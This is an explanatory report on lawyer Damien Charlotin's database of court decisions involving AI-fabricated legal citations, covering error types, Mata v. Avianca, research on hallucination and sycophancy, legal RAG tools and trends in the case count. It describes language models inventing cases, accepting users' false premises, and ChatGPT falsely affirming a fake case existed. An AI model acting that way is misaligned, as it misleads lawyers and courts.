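# Damien Charlotin on the reliability of language models in legal practice

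## Charlotin's work and explanation of false citations

Damien Charlotin is a French lawyer, data scientist and lecturer who keeps a public list of court decisions about material that AI systems made up. These systems are mostly language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from an enormous body of text which words tend to follow others, and use this to write new text. False output presented as fact is usually called a hallucination. In court papers, it is typically a reference to an earlier decision that no court issued. Such references matter because courts in the United States, Britain and other common-law countries follow earlier rulings, so a lawyer who cites an invented one points the judge to law that doesn't exist.

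Charlotin worked on legal citations well before chatbots began generating false ones. Robert's (2026) ABA Journal profile, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, describes him as a self-proclaimed geek from Brittany who grew up playing video games and learning to code. As a doctoral student at Cambridge in 2020, he built a database of nearly 200,000 legal citations to accompany his thesis on citing authorities in international disputes. That led him to teach legal data analysis, essentially coding for lawyers, at HEC Paris and Sciences Po. He also works in international litigation and arbitration, according to his author page at LLRX, a site about legal research and technology, and he writes a newsletter called *Artificial Authority*.

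The database, AI Hallucination Cases, dates from April 2025. Charlotin was teaching the limits of language models in law and noticed how little data anyone had on hallucinations. "I wanted to be sure that hallucinations were actually an issue," he told Robert. By late November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases. He has also built an automated reference checker on top of the database, so he has a stake in the problem. In September 2025 he expected an exponential rise in cases, but in November 2026 he thought there weren't that many. His explanation of why models invent citations comes from short remarks to reporters, and most of it can be compared with research.

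### Three kinds of error

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin labels what went wrong in each decision. Three labels describe most of the problems: "fabricated", "false quotes" and "misrepresented".

A fabricated citation refers to a case, statute or other authority that does not exist. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example from a Nevada lawsuit, where a self-represented litigant (a party without a lawyer) cited a nonexistent case, "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". A false quotation attributes to an authority, real or invented, words that do not appear in it. In a Colorado lawsuit, the plaintiff attributed a sentence about the courts' power "to police themselves" to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision that does not contain the sentence. A misrepresented authority is a real source cited for something it does not say. A defence lawyer in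 Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real case, for a rule about what a defamation plaintiff has to prove, which the opinion does not address.

The categories can overlap in practice. Liu and colleagues describe a brief that gave one case's name with a database number belonging to a different case, and they count this as a separate type. The distinction between fabrication and misrepresentation still matters for anyone checking a filing, because looking up a fabricated citation usually exposes it, while a misrepresented authority passes that check. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant (2026)* argues more generally that evaluations should test the relation between each legal claim and the authority offered for it, since a real citation does not by itself show that the authority supports the claim.

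### A template and how to fill it

Charlotin told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that legal citations always look the same, so "it's easy for an AI to follow a template and generate fake ones" (The Star, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*). He added that no lawyer knows all past cases, so the only way to find out whether a citation is real is to check it.

The best-known invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), shows how little is needed to fill the template. In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca answered that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and the March 2023 brief relied on *Varghese*.

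| Part of the citation | What it means | Why it is easy to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd. | The two parties | A surname and an airline are all that a dispute over a flight needs |
| 925 | The volume of the law report | A number in the right range looks right |
| F.3d | The Federal Reporter, third series, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts | The abbreviation never varies |
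| 1339 | The page on which the decision begins | Nothing in the number shows which case is there |
| 11th Cir. | The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit | There are only thirteen such courts to choose from |
| 2019 | The year of the decision | It only has to fit the volume |

The year did fit the volume. When the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2023) ordered Mata's lawyers to explain themselves, it noted that page 1339 of volume 925 falls within a real decision that begins on page 1291 and was issued in 2019 by a different appeals court. (The court called that decision *A.D. v. Azar* in its May order and *J.D. v. Azar* in June, which shows that people also make citation errors.) The purported opinion also had a correctly formatted docket number, which belonged to another case, and a panel of three real judges, one of whom sat on another circuit. Almost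 every piece was plausible on its own, so nobody could tell just by looking that the combination was false.

The text behind the citation was much worse, and Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, called its legal analysis "gibberish". The text opens with a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then moves to an Anish Varghese whom the airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. It switches between two kinds of bankruptcy without explanation and breaks off without a conclusion. It also contains all three kinds of error. It cites *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital*, which does not exist. It attributes a passage on the Montreal Convention to *El Al v. Tseng*, a real Supreme Court decision that does not contain it. It relies on *In re Rimstat* for a point about bankruptcy, but that decision concerns lawyers' misconduct.

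So, at least in early 2023, language models imitated citations well but reasoning poorly. Charlotin told NPR in April 2026, in Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, that AI is "just too good — but not perfect". He presumably meant something like this: users would learn to check a tool that was usually wrong, but they lose the habit with one that is usually right. That is a claim about people, so an experiment on models alone can't test it.

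No lawyer knows every case, and research suggests that models err most on the cases lawyers are least likely to recognise. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, put more than 800,000 queries about American federal cases to four models. The best, GPT-4, answered falsely 58% of the time and the worst, Llama 2, 88%. Those rates are now out of date, but they varied in a revealing way. Errors were rarest for the Supreme Court and most common for the district courts, and among Supreme Court cases, most models made far fewer errors on the most prominent tenth. Later models have probably made recognition harder still, because the real cases they cite are less prominent. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the real cases that GPT-3.5 cited were mostly landmarks, with a median of over 500 citations each, while for GPT-4o models the median fell as low as 105.

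### Why a model guesses

A template explains how a model can produce a false citation, but not why it does so when it could answer that it has found nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI. The account has two parts, which match two stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the statistical distribution of a large body of text. One might blame its errors on errors in the text, but the argument assumes a perfectly clean text and derives errors anyway. It does so by comparing writing with a simpler task, which the paper calls Is-It-Valid: given a statement, decide whether it is valid or an error. Any language model can do this task after a fashion. One takes the probability that the model assigns to a statement and counts the statement as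 valid if the probability is above a set threshold. Now suppose that half the test statements are valid and half are random plausible errors. The paper proves that

$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of false statements in what the model writes, and err_iiv is its error rate on the Is-It-Valid task. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, so |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from actual frequencies at that threshold, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. A model that can't tell true statements of some type from false ones will therefore write false ones, at roughly twice the rate at which it misjudges such statements.

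Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only if the date appears in its training text. For facts like this, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of questions about birthdays wrong.

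The paper does not discuss legal citations, but they seem to combine both types. Their form is like spelling, which models master, while the link between a particular case and page 1339 is like a birthday. Landmark cases recur in thousands of later opinions and a minor ruling may appear only once, which would produce the pattern that Dahl and colleagues measured. Similarly, *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reported that 66.9% of the models' references to precedents were hallucinations, compared with 14.8% of their references to statutes. One likely reason is that there are far fewer statutes than precedents and writers repeat them far more often, though the study did not isolate this cause.

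In the second stage, post-training, developers try to turn this raw model into a reliable assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field scores its tests encourages models to keep guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 30% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns zero. Guessing scores higher on average at any level of confidence above zero, so a developer who tunes models to score well on such tests will end up with models that guess. Of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

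The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target in the question and set the penalty for errors accordingly. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. The same 30% guess now has an expected score of −6 (0.3 − 6.3), so the model does better to abstain. Legal practice already penalises errors in a similar way, since a lawyer loses far more from a false citation than from a missing one.

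"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a mathematical argument only for pretrained models. Its account of post-training is an argument from incentives, supported by a survey of tests, and it includes no experiment that trains the same model under two marking schemes to compare the results. The paper also does not claim that hallucination is inevitable, since a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Still, it fills the gap in Charlotin's account fairly well. The model has learned what a citation looks like but has no reliable record of most cases, and its training has rewarded giving an answer over admitting that it doesn't know.

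### Hard arguments and the wish to please

Charlotin told CalMatters in September 2025 that the harder a legal argument is to make, the more a model will tend to hallucinate, because models "will try to please you". He said the user's confirmation bias then kicks in (LAist, *LA attorney issued historic fine over ChatGPT fabrications*).

*Mata* fits the description closely. Schwartz wanted to show that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and Avianca's lawyers replied that he had cited no existing authority for this. According to Judge Castel, Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that the time limit is paused, rather than asking an open question. ChatGPT hedged, then agreed with him, but cited no cases. Schwartz went on to ask for supporting case law, then for specific holdings (the points of law that courts had decided), then for "more cases", and the chatbot,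 in Castel's words, "complied by making them up".

One case proves little, though, and the claim combines two separate ideas: that models go along with what the user wants or assumes, and that they invent more as real support for an argument runs out.

Researchers call the tendency to give way sycophancy. It probably arises because developers tune models on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. "Wanting to please" is shorthand for this effect of training. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) summarises earlier work that supports this explanation and says the method has "inadvertently incentivized" agreement over truth.

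In 2024, Dahl and colleagues tested whether language models would accept false premises in legal questions. They asked for details of a dissent by a judge who had not dissented, and for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a decision it had never overruled. Three of the four models often answered as if the premise were true. Llama 2 almost always rejected the premise, but frequently by wrongly stating that the real case or judge didn't exist.

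More recent experiments show the same weakness on general questions, to widely varying degrees. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model designed to run on a user's device invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, while wrongly refusing under 1% of sound ones. Other small models did far better, including a Llama model whose rate was 56 percentage points lower. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested a situation closer to the lawyer's. Models objected to a false statement less often when a user included it in a request for information than when the user asked them to verify it. They also objected less often when the user attributed the error to a textbook than to a friend. When they did correct the user, they tended to mix the correction with agreement. Qwen 3.5 models showed a smaller gap between the two kinds of request than the others, so training can reduce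 this tendency.

That is decent support for the idea that models give way, but weaker support for Charlotin's "because", since a model may also invent authority when nobody is there to please. An experiment in Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) suggests this. It used 5,314 passages from American court opinions, each with five candidate holdings, and models had to pick the one that the court attributed to the case it was citing. In 1,670 of the items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and added "none of these" as a sixth option. The question was neutral, and no user was pushing for an answer. Six text-generating models still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items.

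The models were mostly small and cheap, and Demir ran them at low reasoning settings, so the figures don't show how the strongest systems perform. The task also involves matching a real holding to the wrong case, which is closer to misrepresenting authority than to fabricating it. But Kalai and colleagues would predict the same result solely from how tests are marked. If that explanation is right, a hard argument is dangerous mainly because there are no cases to cite when the user asks for them, and the user's wishes make an existing tendency worse.

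There is little direct evidence on whether models invent more when an argument is harder to support. Dahl and colleagues found more errors on more complex tasks, with an error rate of at least 63% when they asked for a case's central holding. But they measured complexity by how much a model must know about a decision, which has little to do with how well the law supports an argument. A legal study that Demir cites is more relevant. Researchers told models to stop if an argument had no factual basis, and most of the models produced arguments anyway. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests, as a plausible inference rather than a measured result, that self-represented litigants will suffer most, because a model may accept their mistaken ideas about the law and build on them.

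Charlotin's database cannot test his claim about hard arguments. It records the court, the date, who used the AI, which tool they used, the kind of error and the court's response, but not the strength of the underlying argument. Even if he added that, the database would contain only filings that went wrong, with no matching set of hard arguments that a chatbot handled properly. To test the claim properly, researchers could choose legal questions on which the precedents clearly favour one side, ask the same model to argue each side, and count the invented cases. Until someone does that, the claim remains a reasonable conjecture based on his reading of a great many of these decisions.

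The last part of his account concerns the user. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a 2025 article in a Harvard journal on misinformation, suggests that the authoritative tone of hallucinated text may invite trust and shallow reading, which is plausible but again more a framework than a finding. Schwartz's testimony illustrates how this might happen. He looked for the full text of *Varghese*, couldn't find it, and supposed that it might be unpublished or hard to get. At some point he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that the case "does indeed exist". Castel accepted only part of this story and found that Schwartz had consciously avoided the truth, though an outside observer would struggle to distinguish that from confirmation bias.

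## Whether newer models and legal research tools reduce the problem

Schwartz used a general-purpose chatbot in early 2023, and both chatbots and the products sold to lawyers have changed a great deal since. Charlotin discusses that change most fully in *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, an LLRX article that the blog beSpacific listed on 5 June 2026. He considers both kinds of tool "much better now than they used to be" and calls people who still quote a 2024 Stanford study against today's products "foolish and cringe". But he finds it equally foolish to believe that some technique has stopped models from hallucinating, because hallucinations constantly appear in practice.

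Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly support Charlotin. The improvement is clearest for the strongest general models. It is harder to confirm for the legal products that large firms buy, because the biggest vendors did not take part in a 2025 comparison that could have shown it.

### How retrieval helps and how it fails

Many legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of legal texts and gives the passages it finds to a language model along with the user's question. The model then writes its answer from those passages. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the Stanford study, uses the year of *Brown v. Board of Education* as an example. A model on its own produces the year from memory, but with RAG the system looks up the case and the model copies the year from the record. This should help most with facts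 that appeared once or never in the training text, where Kalai and colleagues expect the most errors.

Either step can still go wrong. Most search systems look for similar text, so they may fetch a passage that closely matches the question but comes from another jurisdiction or an outdated law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a test built from Thai court decisions, gives an example. In 2014 the Thai Supreme Court ruled that a woman could not claim her dead sister's old-age payment, because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that reads today's text gets the 2014 case wrong. Across 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), scores fell by 0.25 points on a ten-point scale when the models read the current text of an amended section, and by 0.79 when they were missing a repealed section.

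The model may also misstate what the right document says. In the Stanford study, Westlaw's tool supported a point about deadlines by citing a paragraph that does not exist in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, show that the search method and the language model both affect how often answers contain unsupported claims. They paired two search methods with four language models and asked the eight resulting systems about the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and Luxembourg's civil code. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. On the GDPR, GPT-5's rate was 20% with a keyword search and 36% with a search that compares meanings. On the civil code, with the same keyword search, the rate was 8% for GPT-5 and 46% for a small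 Llama model. Most faulty answers had only one unsupported claim, which is easy to overlook in a long answer. GPT-5 with keyword search averaged 18 claims per answer on the GDPR.

Retrieval doesn't stop models from going along with the user either. Das and colleagues asked systems questions with false premises, such as how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't. Many systems accepted such premises and built their answers on them. The study used laboratory systems and models that are now old, so its percentages are not error rates for any current product.

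### What the vendors promised

In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw tool, according to Magesh and colleagues. Charlotin became interested in such claims because people who file false citations often say they trusted a vendor. One attorney who had used a drafting product called Eve said the company had assured his firm in training sessions that it had safeguards. Charlotin suspected that vendors had once advertised hallucination-free products and later backed down, so he compared archived copies of their websites with the current ones.

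LexisNexis fits that suspicion best. In spring 2024 one of its vice presidents published a post called "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". "Trustworthy" has since replaced "Hallucination-Free" in the title, and the opening paragraph that repeated the claim is gone, although the Australian version of the post still has the original title and paragraph. The promise was narrower than the title suggests, because it covered only linked citations and the post disclaimed perfection. A company could plausibly keep such a promise, since ordinary software can check that a link leads to a real document, but it is much harder to check that the document supports the sentence beside it.

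An attorney in an American case quoted the deleted paragraph to justify relying on Lexis+ AI. The court fined him $3,500 and ordered him to inform the Bar.

The other large vendors have a more mixed record. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in August 2023, had said that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters also said that Westlaw Precision avoided hallucinations, but in the same text it told attorneys to check the sources, and in later marketing it promised only to reduce or minimise errors. Until mid-2024, vLex said its Vincent AI would "ensure only real cases and materials are referenced". It then adopted the motto "trust but verify", though in February 2025 it was still contrasting Vincent with general-purpose tools "prone to hallucination". Charlotin found little sign that Harvey, a legal AI start-up, had ever promised perfection, and he praised it for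 being open about its hallucination rate.

His first guess was only partly right. The main vendors had been more careful than he expected, though most had overclaimed at some point and then retreated, at least implicitly. The review covers only written material on the web, and he thinks it likely that sales and training staff were more optimistic, "or reckless". That is a serious gap, since the Eve customer was talking about training sessions, which web archives don't record. A clean record also proves little where few pages survive, as with the start-up Legora. The edits show that vendors came to see the old promise as unsafe to make, but they don't show that the products improved.

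### The Stanford study and later tests

Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI, Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and, for comparison, GPT-4 on more than 200 legal questions. They registered their plan in advance and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. The legal tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Westlaw's tool was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal tools. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to over 60% of the questions.

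These figures are now out of date, as Charlotin says, and people often misread them. For example, *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), a paper on legal hallucination, wrongly reports that the study found "fabricated citations" in 17–33% of responses. The study counted any false statement of law, whether or not the answer invented a source.

No equally good study has retested the same products. The closest is a comparison that the testing company Vals AI published in October 2025, using 200 research questions typical of private practice. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that every AI system, including the general-purpose one, beat the human lawyers. Vals AI sent each question once, with no follow-up, and half the score depended on accuracy. But according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform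 Lawyers* (2025), Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. vLex had agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test did not suit enterprise tools.

Vendors also run their own tests. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a review by experienced attorneys of Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel on 50 complex tasks. Thomson Reuters designed both the benchmark and the product, so outsiders should want an independent evaluation. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw bench* presents American case-law problems that Harvey chose because leading models could not solve them even with web search. These problems confirm that models can still fail at hard research, but they don't measure how often models fail at ordinary research.

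Charlotin's database adds some indirect evidence. The Star reported in June 2026 that his data suggested specialised tools are more reliable than chatbots, though not immune. However, eDiscovery Today's *Attorneys Are Blaming Legal AI Technology Vendors for Hallucinations* relays his comment to Law360 that only about 10% of entries name the tool. ChatGPT is named most often, but he suspects that self-represented litigants account for this and that lawyers are less willing to name a legal product. Nobody can calculate error rates from these entries without knowing how many briefs people write with each tool. The entries are better evidence against the claim that a product never hallucinates, since most major vendors appear at least once, though an entry may rest only on what a lawyer in trouble told the court. Some vendors sent emails that Charlotin called "low-key threatening", objecting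 to being listed.

Independent researchers can test general models much more easily. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight models, each of which had been the default in free ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They checked over 8,000 case citations and counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name and reference did not match. The share of false citations fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but it was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, so a newer model is not always safer. Newer models also put more citations into each document, which gives them more chances to err.

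GPT-5.1 is a year old, and the strongest models of November 2026 do far better in *NitiBench+*. When models answered 500 questions on Thai law from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 statute sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. The weakest open-weight model invented 53% of the sections it cited. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none of the sections they cited.

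Training a model for law helped less than one might expect. When answering from memory, a legal version of GLM 5.3 Flash invented 11.1% of the sections it cited, compared with 14.9% for the original. Another legal model, OpenThai 2.0 Legal, never called the search tool, and 19.4% of the sections it cited did not exist. A lawyer choosing a product should therefore ask which model it runs on and whether that model actually searches, rather than rely on the label "legal".

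These results support Charlotin's claim of great improvement, but the Thai test counts invented statute sections. Lawyers usually get into trouble for invented court decisions, which the Japanese bar exam study found far more common. A model that never invents a Thai statute might still invent an American district court ruling. Repeating the experiment by Liu and colleagues with the latest models would resolve most of this uncertainty.

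### What 99.9% accuracy would leave

In a footnote to the marketing review, Charlotin doubts whether generated text can ever be "accurate". He argues that because a language model is probabilistic, anyone who relies on it is "getting lucky" when the output matches the facts, even if that happens 99.9% of the time. He calls this "a galaxy-brained take" and concedes that 99.9% may be good enough for most uses.

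"Luck" seems too strong a word for a process that is right 999 times in 1,000, because training has tied its output to the facts, however loosely. But the footnote is right that the way the model writes doesn't guarantee that any particular citation is correct, whereas a database lookup either finds the case or doesn't.

The practical question is how many errors such a rate would leave. Charlotin doesn't say what the 99.9% measures. Suppose that it is the chance that a single citation is correct, that errors are independent of each other, and that nobody checks the brief before filing. For a brief with 30 citations,

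$$P(\text{at least one false citation}) = 1 - 0.999^{30} \approx 0.03$$

so about 3% of briefs would contain a false citation. A firm that files 1,000 such briefs would cite 30,000 authorities and get about 30 of them wrong, spread over nearly as many briefs. In practice errors probably cluster in difficult arguments. The expected total would still be 30, but fewer briefs would contain them.

The same calculation with measured rates shows how much depends on the model:

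| Model and task | False citations | Chance that a brief has at least one | Expected number in 1,000 briefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, American legal drafting (Liu and colleagues) | 6.57% | 87% | 1,971 |
| Best mid-2024 GPT-4o, same task (Liu and colleagues) | 1.23% | 31% | 369 |
| Charlotin's hypothetical tool | 0.1% | 3% | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Thai statutes from memory (Akarajaradwong and colleagues) | 0.02% | 0.6% | 6 |

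The last row is only a rough indication because it comes from a different task and rests on a single error. A tool that made no errors in 6,157 citations could still have a true error rate as high as about one in 2,000. To produce only one bad brief in 1,000, a tool would need to be right about 99.997% of the time.

Charlotin's concession therefore holds better for some uses than for others. At 99.9%, a lawyer looking for cases to read would hardly notice the errors, because each false lead takes only a minute to rule out. A firm that filed 1,000 briefs a year without checking them would submit a false citation to a judge about every 12 days. The calculation covers only whether the authority exists, so it leaves out real cases cited for the wrong point.

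### Fewer invented cases and subtler errors

By November 2026 Charlotin sounded more confident. He told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue" that can be fixed to some extent, and he attributed the fall in recorded cases during 2026 mostly to better models and tools. This view is reasonable for invented cases, since a system that searches a good database and checks every reference against it should rarely let one through. The qualification "to some extent" also keeps his remark compatible with his June footnote.

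A week before Robert's profile, on 16 November, Texas Lawyer reported in a headline that fake citations are falling and that subtler errors may be taking their place. The legal technology commentator Kennedy (2026), in *The Expanding Minefield of Legal AI*, also sees a "subtle but dangerous shift" away from the glaring errors that have preoccupied the industry. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that "quietly hurt the client".

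Two cases show how one kind of error can turn into another. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 over seven quotations that were missing from the decisions he cited or misrepresented them. A law clerk had caught fabricated quotations in the first draft, according to The Star. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the new version without reviewing it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who dealt with false quotations by removing the quotation marks but leaving the false statements of law. This made the errors harder to find, because a reader can search for a quotation but has to read the whole case to find out that a paraphrase is wrong. The Court of Chancery ruled on sanctions in that case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, on 13 November.

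It is less clear that subtler errors are becoming more common. They may just make up a larger share of the remaining errors as invented cases disappear, or judges may have started looking for them. Courts also miss subtler errors more easily than invented rules, which one software executive called "findable eventually" in the Law Gazette. To show growth, researchers would have to check whether each case cited in comparable briefs from several years supports the point it is cited for. Liu and colleagues' comparison of eight models can't answer the question because its rates exclude cases cited for points they don't support.

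However, there is good evidence that these errors persist in the best models. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues supplied the exact statute sections on which the court had relied, the proprietary models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers and a different result in the rest.

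## What the case count can and cannot show

When Charlotin credits better models and tools for the decline in 2026, he assumes that fewer recorded cases mean fewer false filings. But his database consists of court decisions, and a false citation has to pass through several stages before a court decision mentions it.

### How a false citation becomes an entry

Charlotin lists a decision if it discusses the use of AI more than in passing and the court "explicitly found (or implied)" that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough. He also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the alleged AI use, which he calls "a judgment call on my part". He says the list does not track all fake citations.

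The entries vary a lot. In one from 2023, an Australian appeal court said only that a self-represented man might have had help from a program such as ChatGPT. Another, from Manchester, is based on a press report and shows no clear sign of a formal decision. *Mata* counts as one entry, although Charlotin lists ten fabricated citations, one false quotation and seven misrepresented authorities in it. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October 2026 and found a professional sanction marked in only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers.

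A false citation is counted only if someone notices it, and opponents often don't. According to Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a California appeals court in *Noland v. Land of the Free* imposed a sanction of about $10,000 for invented citations but refused to award the other side its legal fees because it should have caught the errors itself. Currier (2026) reposted an ABA Journal report that several courts had admonished lawyers for missing fake citations in their opponents' filings. The errors people notice are mostly obvious ones. Burton, in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, found invented cases or citations in 91% of 342 American cases up to October 2025.

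An error can enter Charlotin's database only if a judge writes about it. Clio describes a lawyer who privately told her opponent that his brief contained hallucinated citations. He threatened her with sanctions, then refiled a corrected brief about a week later without acknowledging the error. If the court never mentioned the episode, the database could not include it. Judges also differ in how much they say. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit bankruptcy appeal in which the majority merely reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge complained of "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations" and wanted sanctions. Charlotin suspected in July 2025 that there were "many, many, many more" cases, because courts and parties find them embarrassing and prefer not to address them (MPR News' *A recent high-profile case of AI hallucination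 serves as a stark warning* (2025)).

The decision must also be accessible. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there. Even so, that coverage is uneven. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found about 720 federal and 340 state cases in the database at the start of June, although state and local courts handle over 90% of civil litigation. One reason is that a single system, PACER, holds federal filings, while state records are scattered.

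Finally, Charlotin has to find the decision, which he does through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He seems to do this well. UNC Law Library reports that in early June, when he had 1,058 American cases, the legal research service Lexis had attached its hallucination warning to 889 decisions and Westlaw had attached its own to 797. Matching the three lists case by case would show how many decisions are missing from each, but it would not reveal false citations that no judge wrote about.

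### From exponential growth to a falling count

Charlotin has changed his reading of the trend several times. In September 2025 he had 376 cases, 244 of them American, and told Fortune "we were on an exponential curve" (Paoli, in *LexisNexis exec says it's 'a matter of time'*). He was then adding two or three cases a day. By December he was adding five or six a day and had 712 in total, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). In April 2026 he told NPR that the rate was still increasing and mentioned a day with ten cases from ten courts (Michigan Public).

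A few weeks later, however, he said the database had been on a plateau of about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter "for the past two or three months" (Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*). By late November, Robert had reported 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, out of a total of 2,334.

The total is clearly no longer growing exponentially. It nearly doubled between September and the end of December 2025, and at that pace it would have passed 4,000 by November 2026. It is harder to say whether the number of new cases per quarter is now falling, because counts for recent quarters are always incomplete. The first-quarter figure of 462 is well above the plateau Charlotin described in the spring, which suggests he kept finding older decisions.

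The published totals show how large this effect can be. The four quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. Bloomberg's total on 29 December 2025 was 712, so Charlotin must have found about 230 of the older decisions after that date, raising the count for those years by nearly a third. The third quarter of 2026 had ended less than eight weeks before Robert's article appeared. Another 59 late finds would bring that quarter's count level with the second quarter's, if the second quarter gained none.

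Statisticians call this problem right-censoring, which means the newest data are incomplete because some events have not yet shown up. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, explain it with an imaginary court in which half the cases last six months and half last eighteen. Among recently filed cases, only the short ones have finished, so anyone who averages the finished cases will conclude that the court has become twice as fast. They solve this by giving every case the same follow-up time. Charlotin could do the same by using old copies of his list to compare quarters as each stood eight weeks after it ended.

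Another check is to count cases by when Charlotin added them, rather than when they were decided. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad as You Think* (2026) gives 982 cases for 3 March. The database's own page showed 1,455 on 17 May, and Vaquill found 2,184 in the 10 October version.

| Period | Cases added | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 to 3 March 2026 | 270 | 4.2 |
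| 3 March to 17 May | 473 | 6.3 |
| 17 May to 10 October | 729 | 5.0 |
| 10 October to 23 November | 150 | 3.4 |

The dates come from the articles or the database's last update, so the averages are approximate. The spring peak probably includes much of the 2025 backlog. Late finds can't explain the low autumn rate, because they count on the day Charlotin adds them. He is finding fewer cases, though he may have been searching less. The fourth-quarter count also suggests a decline. At 117 cases in 54 days, the full quarter would have about 200, though later finds will raise that.

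By Vaquill's count, American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, then to 361 in 2026 by early October. So 2026 can be the worst year so far even if entries have declined during the year.

### What could make the count fall

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people file 2,000 documents with false citations every quarter. Opponents or court staff notice half of them, 80% of the resulting decisions are accessible, and Charlotin finds 95% of those. The only thing that changes is how often judges write about the problem.

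| Stage | Earlier quarter | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Filings with false citations | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Someone notices (50%) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The judge writes about it (60%, then 50%) | 600 | 500 |
| The decision is accessible (80%) | 480 | 400 |
| Charlotin finds it (95%) | 456 | 380 |

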